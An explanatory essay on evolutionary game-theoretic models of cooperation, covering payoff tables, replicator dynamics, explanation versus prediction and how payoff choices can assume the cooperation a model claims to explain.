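# When a model of cooperation assumes what it should explain: payoff tuning, prediction and explanation

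## What a model of the evolution of cooperation contains

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price gave it its modern form in a 1973 paper on why fighting animals so often avoid injuring each other. Researchers in biology, economics and philosophy have since used it to study how cooperation could evolve. A typical model has only three parts, which are a table of payoffs, a population of agents who play against one another, and a rule that makes behaviours with higher payoffs more common.

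The modeller chooses the numbers in the payoff table. If they leave cooperators better off than defectors (those who withhold cooperation) in every encounter, cooperation will spread, but so would any other behaviour with the same payoffs. Such a model reproduces cooperation without explaining it. Other modelling choices can cause the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports the complaint that a modeller can get nearly any result by adjusting the dynamics and the starting conditions. Whether the complaint holds against a particular model depends on what its builder was free to choose, so this report describes the parts of a model first.

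### Two players, four payoffs

In the simplest game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns one of four payoffs: R (the "reward") when both cooperate, P (the "punishment") when both defect, T (the "temptation") for defecting on a cooperator, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) for cooperating with a defector.

A player's best reply depends on how R compares with T if the other player cooperates, and on how S compares with P if the other player defects. Each comparison can go either way, which gives four games.

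The Prisoner's Dilemma has T > R > P > S. Defection pays more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators would. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simpler example. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue, and each decides alone whether to give their cap to the other. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap leaves each with 3, and no swap leaves each with 1. Someone who keeps their cap and receives the other has 4, and someone who gives and gets nothing has 0. Each does better by 1 by keeping their cap, whatever the other does, but if both keep, each ends up with 1 instead of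 3.

In the Snowdrift game, T > R and S > P, so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) gives the usual story, in which snow blocks a road and at least one of two people has to shovel. Suppose a clear road is worth 3 to each person and the work subtracts 2 in total, shared equally if both shovel. Then two shovellers get 2 each (R), a lone shoveller gets 1 (S) while the other gets 3 (T), and if neither shovels, both get nothing (P).

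In the Stag Hunt, R > T and P > S, so each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together. If both hunt the stag, each gets half, worth 4 (R). If only one hunts the stag, he gets 0 (S) and the other catches hares worth 3 (T). If both chase hares, each gets 2 (P). A hunter who expects his partner to hunt the stag does best to join him, so the reason to chase hares instead is doubt about the partner.

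Harmony, the fourth game, has R > T and S > P, so cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Suppose the owners of two adjoining houses each decide whether to have their chimney swept. Sweeping one chimney costs its owner 1 and lowers the fire risk to both houses, which is worth 2 to each owner. If both sweep, each gains 3. If only one sweeps, that owner gains 1 and the other gains 2. If neither sweeps, both get 0. Each owner does better by sweeping because their own benefit from it exceeds the cost.

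Some writers define the games more narrowly. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) reserves the name Harmony for the full ordering R > T > S > P. Under that definition, the chimney example would not count as Harmony if the neighbour's gain from a swept chimney were only 0.5, because S would exceed T, although sweeping would still be the better choice whatever the neighbour did. The looser definition is more useful here because, as the same paper shows, the differences S − P and T − R determine what happens in the standard population model.

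### The donation game

Much of the literature uses a special Prisoner's Dilemma with only two numbers in it. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the partner receives a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, builds a comparison of five explanations of cooperation on this game. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

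| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Player defects | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

A player who switches from cooperation to defection saves the cost of cooperating, and so gains exactly 1, whether the partner cooperates or defects. This regularity makes the arithmetic easy, but most Prisoner's Dilemmas lack it. The cap exchange has it too, because adding 1 to every entry above, for the cap each player starts with, gives Bill and Rose's table.

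### What a payoff stands for

The 3 and the 1 need a unit, and different disciplines supply different ones.

In biology a payoff stands for an effect on fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect. Maynard Smith and Price included the advantage of winning a contest, the harm of serious injury, and the time and energy wasted. In economics a payoff represents a preference. In the simplest version of the Prisoner's Dilemma only the order of the numbers matters, so a player prefers an outcome numbered 3 to one numbered 2, and replacing the 3 with 300 would make no difference. In models of cultural change, where people take up behaviour by imitation, a payoff stands for how likely others are to copy the person who earned it. Modellers often replace payoffs with money, land or slices of cake, reasoning that everyone wants more of these and that amounts can be compared between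 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this severely limits the problems they can address.

Suppose a biologist writes b = 3 and c = 1 for vampire bats that share blood with hungry roost-mates. If the payoffs are read as fitness, this means that a meal adds three times as much to the receiver's expected offspring as it takes from the giver's. Field workers could in principle check that, though Grüne-Yanoff (2011) notes in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* that such values have been hard to measure. If someone then applies the same payoffs to office workers who cover each other's shifts, and reads them as chances of being copied, the bat data no longer support b = 3. Someone would have to show that colleagues imitate those who receive favours, and how strongly.

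Modellers have not always said when they were moving from one reading to another. Grüne-Yanoff describes how economists adopted the biologists' equations in the 1980s and 1990s and often wrote of "social" or "cultural" selection without specifying what was copied or how. In a 1980 study of strategies that people had submitted to a computer tournament, the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated a strategy's average payoff as proportional to its bearer's expected number of offspring. The economist Robert Sugden was more careful in 1986, insisting that his "utility" was not Darwinian fitness and that learning from experience was not natural selection.

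In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik suspects that even within biology, many payoffs described as lifetime fitness are really the immediate results of one encounter. In an example she takes from the biologist Joan Roughgarden, two nesting birds each either guard the nest or forage. If one guards while the other forages, the guard scores 4 and the forager, which runs a greater risk from predators, scores 2. But a bird that always guards may be punished by its partner or have trouble finding a mate next season, and the 4 doesn't include those effects. Potochnik argues that when partners meet repeatedly and can retaliate, a Prisoner's Dilemma in immediate payoffs becomes something like a Stag Hunt in lifetime fitness.

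### How the population changes

Besides a payoff table, an evolutionary model needs a rule for how each strategy's share of the population changes over time. The most common is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows when its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below.

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large population whose members meet at random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability x, and the average payoffs are

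f = xR + (1 − x)S for cooperators,

g = xT + (1 − x)P for defectors.

The population's average is m = xf + (1 − x)g, and the replicator equation for the cooperators' share is

dx/dt = x(f − m) = x(1 − x)(f − g).

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when either is absent. The sign of f − g determines whether x rises or falls. Since f − g = (1 − x)(S − P) − x(T − R), the payoffs affect it only through S − P and T − R, the two differences that define the four games.

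In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, f − g is −1 at every value of x, so defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators. When nine in ten cooperate, cooperators average 1.7 and defectors 2.7. When one in ten cooperates, cooperators average −0.7 and defectors 0.3. The cooperators' share falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about nine units of time.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out the possible outcomes for two strategies, and each of the four games has its own:

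| Game | T, R, P, S in the example | Outcome under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (caps) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Defectors take over |
| Snowdrift (shovelling) | 3, 2, 0, 1 | A stable mixture, here half and half |
| Stag Hunt (hunters) | 3, 4, 2, 0 | Cooperators take over if they start above two-thirds, defectors if they start below |
| Harmony (chimneys) | 2, 3, 0, 1 | Cooperators take over |

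The mixture in the Snowdrift game and the threshold in the Stag Hunt both lie where f = g, at x = (S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]. A modeller who knows only how people rank the outcomes cannot predict x, because it depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Raising T from 3 to 5 in the shovelling example, for instance, leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the stable share of shovellers from a half to a quarter.

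The replicator equation suits both biological and cultural models. It follows if individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that it also follows if people occasionally compare their payoff with that of someone chosen at random and, when the other person earned more, switch to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof for players who compare their most recent payoffs rather than their long-run averages. The two derivations need different evidence, which is easy to forget because they lead to the same equation.

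### The choices every modeller makes

Anyone who builds such a model has to choose the payoffs, the strategy set (the behaviours open to the agents), who meets whom, and the update rule by which agents are replaced or copy one another. Each choice can change the result.

A modeller has to choose a game before choosing its payoff values. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, observes that several games can plausibly represent fairness or cooperation but produce quite different results under identical dynamics, so a modeller should justify the choice. The sizes of the payoffs can matter as well as their order. On a grid where agents play only their neighbours, with R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, setting T to 2.8 leads to universal defection, while setting it to 1.2 leads to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, though both games are Prisoner's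 Dilemmas.

The strategy set matters because the replicator equation cannot introduce a strategy that is missing at the start. A population of only cooperators stays that way, even in the donation game, until someone adds a defector. When the same players meet repeatedly, there is no limit to the number of possible strategies, so anyone modelling repeated play has to choose which ones to include.

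Random meeting is a convenient assumption for modelling, but few real populations come close to it. The usual alternative is assortment, written r, which is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. It ranges from 0 for random meeting to 1 when like meets only like. A small amount of assortment can greatly change which strategies evolve. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a game in which two players each demand some of ten slices of cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than ten. He found that equal division evolved from about 62 per cent of starting points under random meeting. With a correlation of 0.2 between like strategies, it is almost certain to evolve.

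Update rules are the least conspicuous of the four. Traulsen and Hauert describe one in which an agent compares itself with a randomly drawn role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(w × difference)). The difference is the agent's own payoff minus the role model's, and the modeller chooses w, the intensity of selection. A cooperator that compares itself with a defector who earned 1 more switches with probability 0.52 at w = 0.1, and almost certainly at w = 10. Under other rules, agents work out the best reply to the current population, so they can adopt a strategy that nobody around them is using.

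The list should also include the starting share of each strategy and the length of the run, at least when the outcome depends on where the population begins, as in the Stag Hunt.

### Why costly cooperation seemed to need explaining

Biologists commonly call a behaviour cooperative if it raises the fitness of others, and altruistic if it also lowers the actor's own fitness. Natural selection can readily explain cooperation of the chimney-sweeping kind, because those who do it benefit overall. In the donation game, however, defectors do better than cooperators in any mixed population. Selection therefore lowers the average payoff per encounter from 2, when everyone cooperates, to 0, when everyone defects. Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises under selection does not rule this out, Nowak explains, because it applies to constant selection, and here an individual's fitness depends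 on how common cooperators are.

Yet cooperation occurs at every level of life. Genes work together in genomes, cells work together in bodies, and people give to charities that will never repay them. Nowak concludes that selection in a well-mixed population needs a further mechanism to produce cooperation, such as repeated meetings, kinship or networks of neighbours. The Prisoner's Dilemma became the standard test for these proposals because it is what Ernst describes as the worst case for cooperation. If cooperators survive there, the reason cannot be a payoff table that favours them in every encounter, but it may still be a favourable choice of strategies, partners or update rule.

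## Say what is to be explained, and what would count as explaining it

"Why is there cooperation?" can mean at least four things: how cooperation began among individuals who had not cooperated before, why it lasts once it is common, why it occurs in one place and not in another, or why it has the form it has (why neighbours respond to a broken promise with a few weeks of coldness, for example, and not with a lifelong feud). A model that explains one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

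### One model, four questions

Suppose the players of a donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, keep the same partner for several rounds. After every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, which makes ten rounds on average. Some players always defect. The rest use Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn 2 in every round, or 20 each on average. When a Tit-for-Tat player meets a defector, the Tit-for-Tat player loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector gains 3 once. Two defectors earn nothing. If a share x of the population uses Tit-for-Tat and partners meet at random, the average totals are

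20x − (1 − x) for Tit-for-Tat,

3x for defectors.

Tit-for-Tat does better whenever x is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent.

This explains well why cooperation lasts. Where nearly everyone uses Tit-for-Tat, a defector earns 3 and everyone else earns 20. But this answer doesn't explain how cooperation began, because a lone Tit-for-Tat player among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0. Tit-for-Tat earns more than defection only if more than one player in eighteen already uses it, and the model contains no process that would bring its use to that level.

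The model only partly explains why cooperation occurs in some places and not others. If the chance of another round falls below one third, a defector does better even when everyone else uses Tit-for-Tat, so cooperation of this kind should not last among people who rarely meet twice. But if two villages both have a 90 per cent chance of another round and only one cooperates, the model's only explanation is that they started on different sides of the threshold.

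The modeller chose the form of cooperation by putting Tit-for-Tat on the list of strategies. If we replace it with a harsher strategy, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects, every number above stays the same. The calculation therefore cannot explain why people forgive.

Robert Axelrod asked a similar list of questions in 1984, when he used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain the informal truces between opposing trenches in the First World War. He asked how the truces started, what sustained them, why they broke down towards the end of the war, and why they were typical of that war and few others. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, find that his model does not address how truces began, or why some three quarters of the front had none. The model also gets the form of retaliation wrong, since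 soldiers usually retaliated about three times over for a breach, whereas Tit-for-Tat retaliates once.

It is fine for a model to answer only one question, as long as its author doesn't claim that it answers more. If every run starts with half the population cooperating, for instance, it is an overclaim to describe the result as the origin of cooperation.

### Why a good predictor may explain nothing

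A falling barometer is a good basis for predicting a storm, but it does not cause the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. This standard example from the philosophy of science counts against an influential 1948 view, in which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated explaining an event and predicting it as the same thing. The statistician Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces much of the later confusion between explanation and prediction to that view.

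In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that separates explanation from prediction. As Northcott and Alexandrova summarise it, to say that a cause explains an effect is to claim that the effect would change if someone intervened to change the cause. Holding a barometer's needle in place would not keep a storm away, so by this test the reading does not explain the storm.

In the study of cooperation, too, something can predict an outcome without explaining it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Suppose a survey finds that villages with a large yearly feast share their irrigation water more fairly. A researcher could use feasts to predict sharing in the next village accurately. Whether the feasts explain the sharing depends on what would happen if a village cancelled its feast. Perhaps people would grow apart and take more than their share of water. Or perhaps both customs come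 from the same families having lived side by side for generations, and cancelling the feast would make no difference.

The Tit-for-Tat model passes Woodward's test on paper. If the chance of another round falls from 90 to 20 per cent, two Tit-for-Tat players average only 2.5 each, less than the 3 a defector gets against one of them. But any model with a number in it will pass on paper, including one whose author picked the payoffs to favour cooperators, since changing the payoffs changes the outcome. Passing matters only if the number represents something a person could change in the world, and if changing it would change behaviour as the model implies. To check this for the Tit-for-Tat model, a researcher would need to compare groups whose members expect to meet again with similar groups whose members do not. Without that evidence, the model provides only a how-possibly explanation, an account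 of how cooperation could have come about.

Some philosophers ask for more than Woodward does. A randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out, it does not by itself show how the drug works. Carl Craver and others hold that a full explanation describes the steps between cause and effect in as much relevant detail as possible. Their critics reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens, for example, would keep only what made a difference to whether the event happened, so an explanation of why a window broke could leave out facts that affected only the exact pattern of the cracks.

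That reply suits simple models of cooperation, but how much a modeller can leave out depends on the question. In the example above, the severity of retaliation doesn't affect whether Tit-for-Tat players outdo unconditional defectors, but it matters a great deal for explaining why cooperation takes the form it does.

### Range is not enough

People have used the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain business strategy, political bargaining, relations between the sexes and animal behaviour. One could argue that it explains these things by bringing them under a single pattern, whatever the causes in each case. Philip Kitcher's 1981 account of explanation as unification best supports this argument, but it requires a unifying theory to be stringent as well as to cover many kinds of case. A stringent theory rules some things out, and without that requirement wide coverage would be too easy to achieve.

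Northcott and Alexandrova argue that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not stringent enough. They cite the idea that people maximise utility, which is so loose that almost any behaviour fits it. Someone who gives money to charity and someone who keeps it can both be described as maximising utility, since one likes giving and the other likes money.

Their criticism is fair when analysts choose the game after seeing the behaviour. They can then describe universal defection as a Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation as Harmony and a mixture as Snowdrift, so no observation could count against their account. The criticism is less fair when they fix the payoffs beforehand. For example, the one-shot donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, random meeting and the replicator equation rules out lasting cooperation, so one well-documented population that met those conditions and kept cooperating would refute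 it. Northcott and Alexandrova think that the missing constraints would most likely have to come from causal knowledge of how people's choices vary with context, and in that case appealing to unification does not avoid Woodward's test.

### Facts the modeller already knew

If a model matches what people do, how much the match counts in the model's favour may depend on whether the modeller used those same facts to build it. Philosophers distinguish accommodation, in which a model fits facts used to build it, from prediction, in which it fits facts that were not used.

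Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the weakness of accommodation to overfitting, which means matching the accidents in a set of data along with the pattern. If a researcher has cooperation rates from ten groups of different sizes, a curve with enough bends will pass through all ten points. But some of those bends will reflect who happened to take part, so the curve will probably miss the rate for an eleventh group.

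The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) retells their argument using two imaginary scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she starts and builds a theory to fit it. If both theories are open to inspection, one can often work out whether Penny's is more likely to be accurate in future without knowing who saw which data first. A formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates a model's future accuracy by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data, and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. If Penny's model has 2 parameters and a log probability of −60, it scores −62. If Annie's has 8 parameters and a log probability of −56, it fits the data better but scores lower,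 at −64.

The history of the two theories matters only when we can't calculate their scores because we don't know exactly what the theories are or how Penny and Annie arrived at them. In that case, Penny's successful predictions are a sign that she did not overfit, whereas Annie's good fit is not. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often scientists can calculate such scores. For simulations of cooperation, being unable to calculate them is a real concern, because readers often can't tell how many versions the author tried before publishing one.

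Some philosophers have long denied that it matters at all whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. In 1843 John Stuart Mill wrote that successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that a hypothesis proposed before the data was more credible only because there was usually some independent reason for proposing it, so a lucky guess gained nothing from coming first. Colin Howson added an example in which the data used to form a hypothesis are clearly good evidence for it. If we draw a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30 per cent of them are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black, even though we got the hypothesis from those draws.

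Howson's example works because nobody doubts the background model of random draws from an urn. John Worrall generalises this point. A theory often has a core that leaves some number open, which modellers call a free parameter. If they need certain data to set that parameter, those data support the finished theory only if there is separate evidence for the core.

In the shovelling example of the Snowdrift game, with every payoff but T as before, the stable share of shovellers is 1/(T − 1). If a researcher observes that a quarter of people shovel, T = 5 fits perfectly. If four fifths had shovelled, T = 2.25 would have fitted just as well, and the researcher could match any other share between none and all by choosing T. A researcher who already has reason to believe that the game is Snowdrift can therefore use the observed share to measure T, but the fit gives no reason to believe that it is.

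Now suppose the council starts giving a reward worth 1 to anyone who clears the road alone, which raises S from 1 to 2. With T still at 5, the model implies that the share of shovellers will rise from a quarter to two fifths. If it does, that supports the Snowdrift model itself, because nobody used the new share to set T. For Worrall, the support would be the same even if the new share had been in the council's records for years before anyone thought of the model.

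Patrick Maher's coin-tossing example is the best-known argument that the order of events can matter. One person announces the results of a hundred tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another records the results of 99 tosses and then guesses the hundredth. Nearly everyone would trust the first person more about the last toss, and Maher's reason is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall replies that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order itself counts, and that Maher's view is a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own.

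The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both care about whether the facts shaped the theory. The date on which someone learned the facts is only a clue to that, though it can be a useful one. A modeller who had seen the council's old records might have picked Snowdrift over the Stag Hunt because of them, without ever putting the figures into a formula. Figures collected after the model was published could not have influenced that choice.

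### Models that do one, both or neither

Explaining and predicting can also require different modelling choices. Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as using a model or algorithm to predict new observations. An explanatory model's equation should match the causal theory as closely as possible, while a predictive model can use any association that holds in new cases.

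Shmueli shows that a false model can even predict better than the true one. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation that no model can remove. Bias comes from getting the form of the relationship wrong, and variance comes from estimating it from a limited sample. Suppose that letting players talk raises cooperation by 2 percentage points, but a small experiment can estimate the effect only with a standard error of 5 points. Leaving talking out of the model adds 4 (2 squared) to the squared error of its predictions, while including it adds 25 (5 squared) on average. The model without talking therefore predicts better, but it can't be used to find out whether talking causes cooperation.

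In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) argue for pursuing explanation and prediction together. The Computational Social Science Lab, which Duncan Watts directs, summarises their scheme as four kinds of work: describing a situation, estimating the effect of changing it, forecasting outcomes in similar situations, and using causal relationships to predict outcomes nobody has yet seen. Hofman and colleagues call the last kind integrative modelling and find it rare.

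All of these combinations occur in research on cooperation. Axelrod's account of the trench truces neither explains nor predicts, if Northcott and Alexandrova are right. He fitted it to an existing history, and it yielded no new predictions that could make up for the gaps in its explanation.

The recurrent neural networks in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (2020) predict cooperation without explaining it. A recurrent neural network is a program that learns to continue sequences by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. Given the first round of a nine-round Prisoner's Dilemma between people, the networks predicted how much the players would cooperate in the other eight. None of the internal numbers stands for a payoff or a motive, so the networks don't explain why the players cooperated.

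*Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016) presents a model that draws on 168,386 decisions from many experiments. The model predicts play from the structure of the game alone, including in experimental designs not used to fit it. The researchers then simulated how best to promote cooperation. Advice based on those simulations requires more than accurate prediction, because it assumes that the patterns in the data would hold if someone deliberately changed the game.

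Economists often assume that people in a repeated game will reach the most cooperative outcome in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022) report in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* that this assumption fits laboratory behaviour poorly. In a later paper with the same title, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder replace it with a simple learning model, in which experience and the payoffs affect only a player's first move with each new partner and every later move depends on what happened in the previous round. The model predicts cooperation in data it was not fitted to at least as well as machine-learning methods that are much harder to interpret. Shmueli suggests using the best available predictions as a benchmark for explanatory models. This model matches that benchmark, and an explanatory model that even comes close to it leaves little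 more to find out.

Studies of punishment show how researchers can explain an effect without being able to predict it in new settings, and how they can do both. They usually use the public goods game, in which group members can pay into a shared fund that the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. If four people play and the fund doubles, each coin paid in returns only half a coin to the person who paid it, so keeping the coin is better for that person but worse for the group. In early experiments, letting players pay to fine one another raised contributions. Because the experimenters introduced the fines, this result passes Woodward's test. But later studies found that the cost of the fines could outweigh the gain from higher contributions. Each study varied only one or two features of the game, so nobody could predict what punishment would do in a new setting.

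Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, with 7,100 participants. They ran games in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players had, but lowered the group's earnings. The effect on earnings varied widely between settings. On a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

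They then fitted a statistical model to the first wave of games and used it to predict how groups with punishment would do in 20 new settings. The model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics accounted for 2 per cent, and none of the 553 people who tried, experts or not, beat the model. With only 20 settings, the model's margin over the academics' average is uncertain, and the range of plausible values just includes zero.

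The model predicted a group's earnings with punishment partly from the earnings in the matching game without punishment. Those earnings did not cause the ones being predicted, but both reflected the same rules. The experimenters set the other inputs themselves, so the effects of those inputs are causal. Whether players could talk mattered most, and longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to fine, but they did not test this. By Woodward's standard, they have explained a good deal about when punishment helps a group, though Craver would still want to know what the players said to one another.

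## Check whether the payoffs already contain the answer

Before asking whether a model explains cooperation, a reader can check whether its author assumed it. If the model has two behaviours and individuals meet at random, the check takes two subtractions.

### Two subtractions

The sign of f − g, the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors', determines whether cooperation spreads. Rearranging the earlier formula for this advantage gives

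advantage = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

R − T is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the partner cooperates, and S − P is the gain when the partner defects. The overall advantage of cooperating is the average of these two gains, weighted by how often a player meets each kind of partner, so it lies between them. If both gains are positive, cooperators do better than defectors in every mixed population, and if both are negative, they do worse. In either case, the starting share of cooperators and the exact payoffs can affect only how fast the population changes.

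Each sign also determines the answer to one of the questions in the previous section. If S − P is positive, a lone cooperator does better than the defectors around it, so the modeller has assumed that cooperation can begin. If R − T is positive, a lone defector does worse than the cooperators around it, so the modeller has assumed that cooperation will last once it is common. A modeller who uses Harmony payoffs has assumed both, because both differences are positive.

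Specialists already know this. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, sort games into four types by these two signs before turning to a harder problem. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) uses the same differences, with the signs reversed, to measure how strong a dilemma is. It calls the case where cooperating gives the higher payoff against both kinds of partner trivial.

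In some models there is only one number to check. A cooperator in the donation game loses 1 whatever the partner does, so R − T and S − P are both −1. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* shows that when payoffs add up in this way, the game can only be a Prisoner's Dilemma or Harmony. Suppose a modeller leaves the partner's benefit at 3 but decides that a cooperator gains 1 by cooperating instead of losing 1. The payoffs become R = 4, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, and cooperators take over instead of dying out. The model adds nothing to the modeller's decision except that a behaviour spreads if it benefits whoever does it.

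### The same curve, forwards and backwards

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The cooperators' advantage is

x(3 − 5) + (1 − x)(0 − 1) = −(1 + x),

which is negative at every x, so cooperation dies out. Now swap T with R and P with S, which gives a Harmony game with R = 5, T = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. The advantage becomes

x(5 − 3) + (1 − x)(1 − 0) = 1 + x,

and cooperation takes over. If the first population starts with 90 per cent cooperators and the second with 4 per cent, their shares of cooperators change as follows:

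| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 90% | 60% | 27% | 10% | 4% |
| Harmony | 4% | 10% | 27% | 60% | 90% |

The bottom row is the top row in reverse. Cooperators win in the Harmony run because the modeller gave them the payoffs that defectors had in the other game. Someone who saw only the Harmony run might think it showed how a few cooperators can win over a population. This is cooperation by construction, meaning that the cooperation follows from an assumption that amounts to it rather than from any cause that the model represents.

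The Harmony curve isn't specific to cooperation. At a concert, for example, each person's view may depend on whether they and the person in front stand or sit. If both sit, each gets 5. Someone who stands while the other sits gets 6, and the one who sits gets 0. If both stand, each gets 2, because the view is no better than when both sit and standing is tiring. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which standing is defection. Standing gains a person 2 when the other stands and 1 when the other sits, so if x is the share who stand, their advantage is 1 + x. Standing therefore spreads from 4 per cent to 90 per cent along exactly the same curve as cooperation did in the Harmony game, but it leaves everyone worse off.

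A modeller who uses Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs assumes the outcome just as much, since the decline of cooperation also follows from the signs of two payoff differences. The model is more interesting because the average payoff falls as the behaviour with the higher payoff spreads, as in the donation game. In the Harmony game the average rises from 0 to 5, as expected. Even so, anyone who uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why cooperation collapsed somewhere has to show that the people there faced those payoffs.

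### All four outcomes from two payoffs

A modeller doesn't have to rewrite the whole table to change the result. With R = 3 and P = 1 throughout, changing only T and S produces every outcome that two strategies can have:

| | S = 0 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma. Advantage −(1 + x): cooperators die out | Snowdrift. Advantage 1 − 3x: a stable mixture with one third cooperating |
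| T = 2 | Stag Hunt. Advantage 2x − 1: cooperators take over if they start above one half and die out if they start below | Harmony. Advantage 1: cooperators take over |

The payoffs in the left-hand column come from a range that researchers use. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) keeps R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and varies T between 1 and 5, so the game changes from a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma as T passes 3.

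The order of the payoffs settles part of the answer even in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games, where their sizes matter too. Cooperation can't disappear from a Snowdrift population, for instance, because a lone cooperator always does better than the defectors around it. "Cooperation survives" is therefore an assumption of such a model, although the share of cooperators may be informative if the payoffs have some independent support.

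The choice between two games can also depend on a single estimate. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) gives a payoff table that fits the shovelling story, with a benefit b from a clear road and a total cost c for the work:

R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b, P = 0.

Here R − T is −c/2, which is always negative, but S − P is b − c, which is positive only if the road is worth clearing alone. With b = 3 and c = 2, the game is the Snowdrift example from earlier in the report, and half the population shovels. If heavier snow raises c to 4, the advantage becomes −(1 + x), as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and nobody ends up shovelling. So if someone sets c at 2 without finding out how hard the work is, they have assumed that some people will keep shovelling.

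The two subtractions are enough only when there are two behaviours. Sasaki and Okada let each player do any amount of the work from none to a full share, and let those amounts change in small steps as players copy one another. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. If players can do only all or nothing, the population settles with half doing a full share and half doing nothing. If they can do part of a share, and the work gets harder as a person does more of it (a cost of 2y + y² for doing an amount y, and a benefit of 5z − z² from a total of z), Sasaki and Okada's equations imply that the two groups converge until everyone does half a share. But if getting started is the hardest part (a cost of 4.5y − 1.5y², with the same benefit), the population splits into people who do a full share and people who do nothing. The four all-or-nothing payoffs are the same in both cases, so a reader who checked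 only those would miss the difference.

### Two gods, two payoff tables

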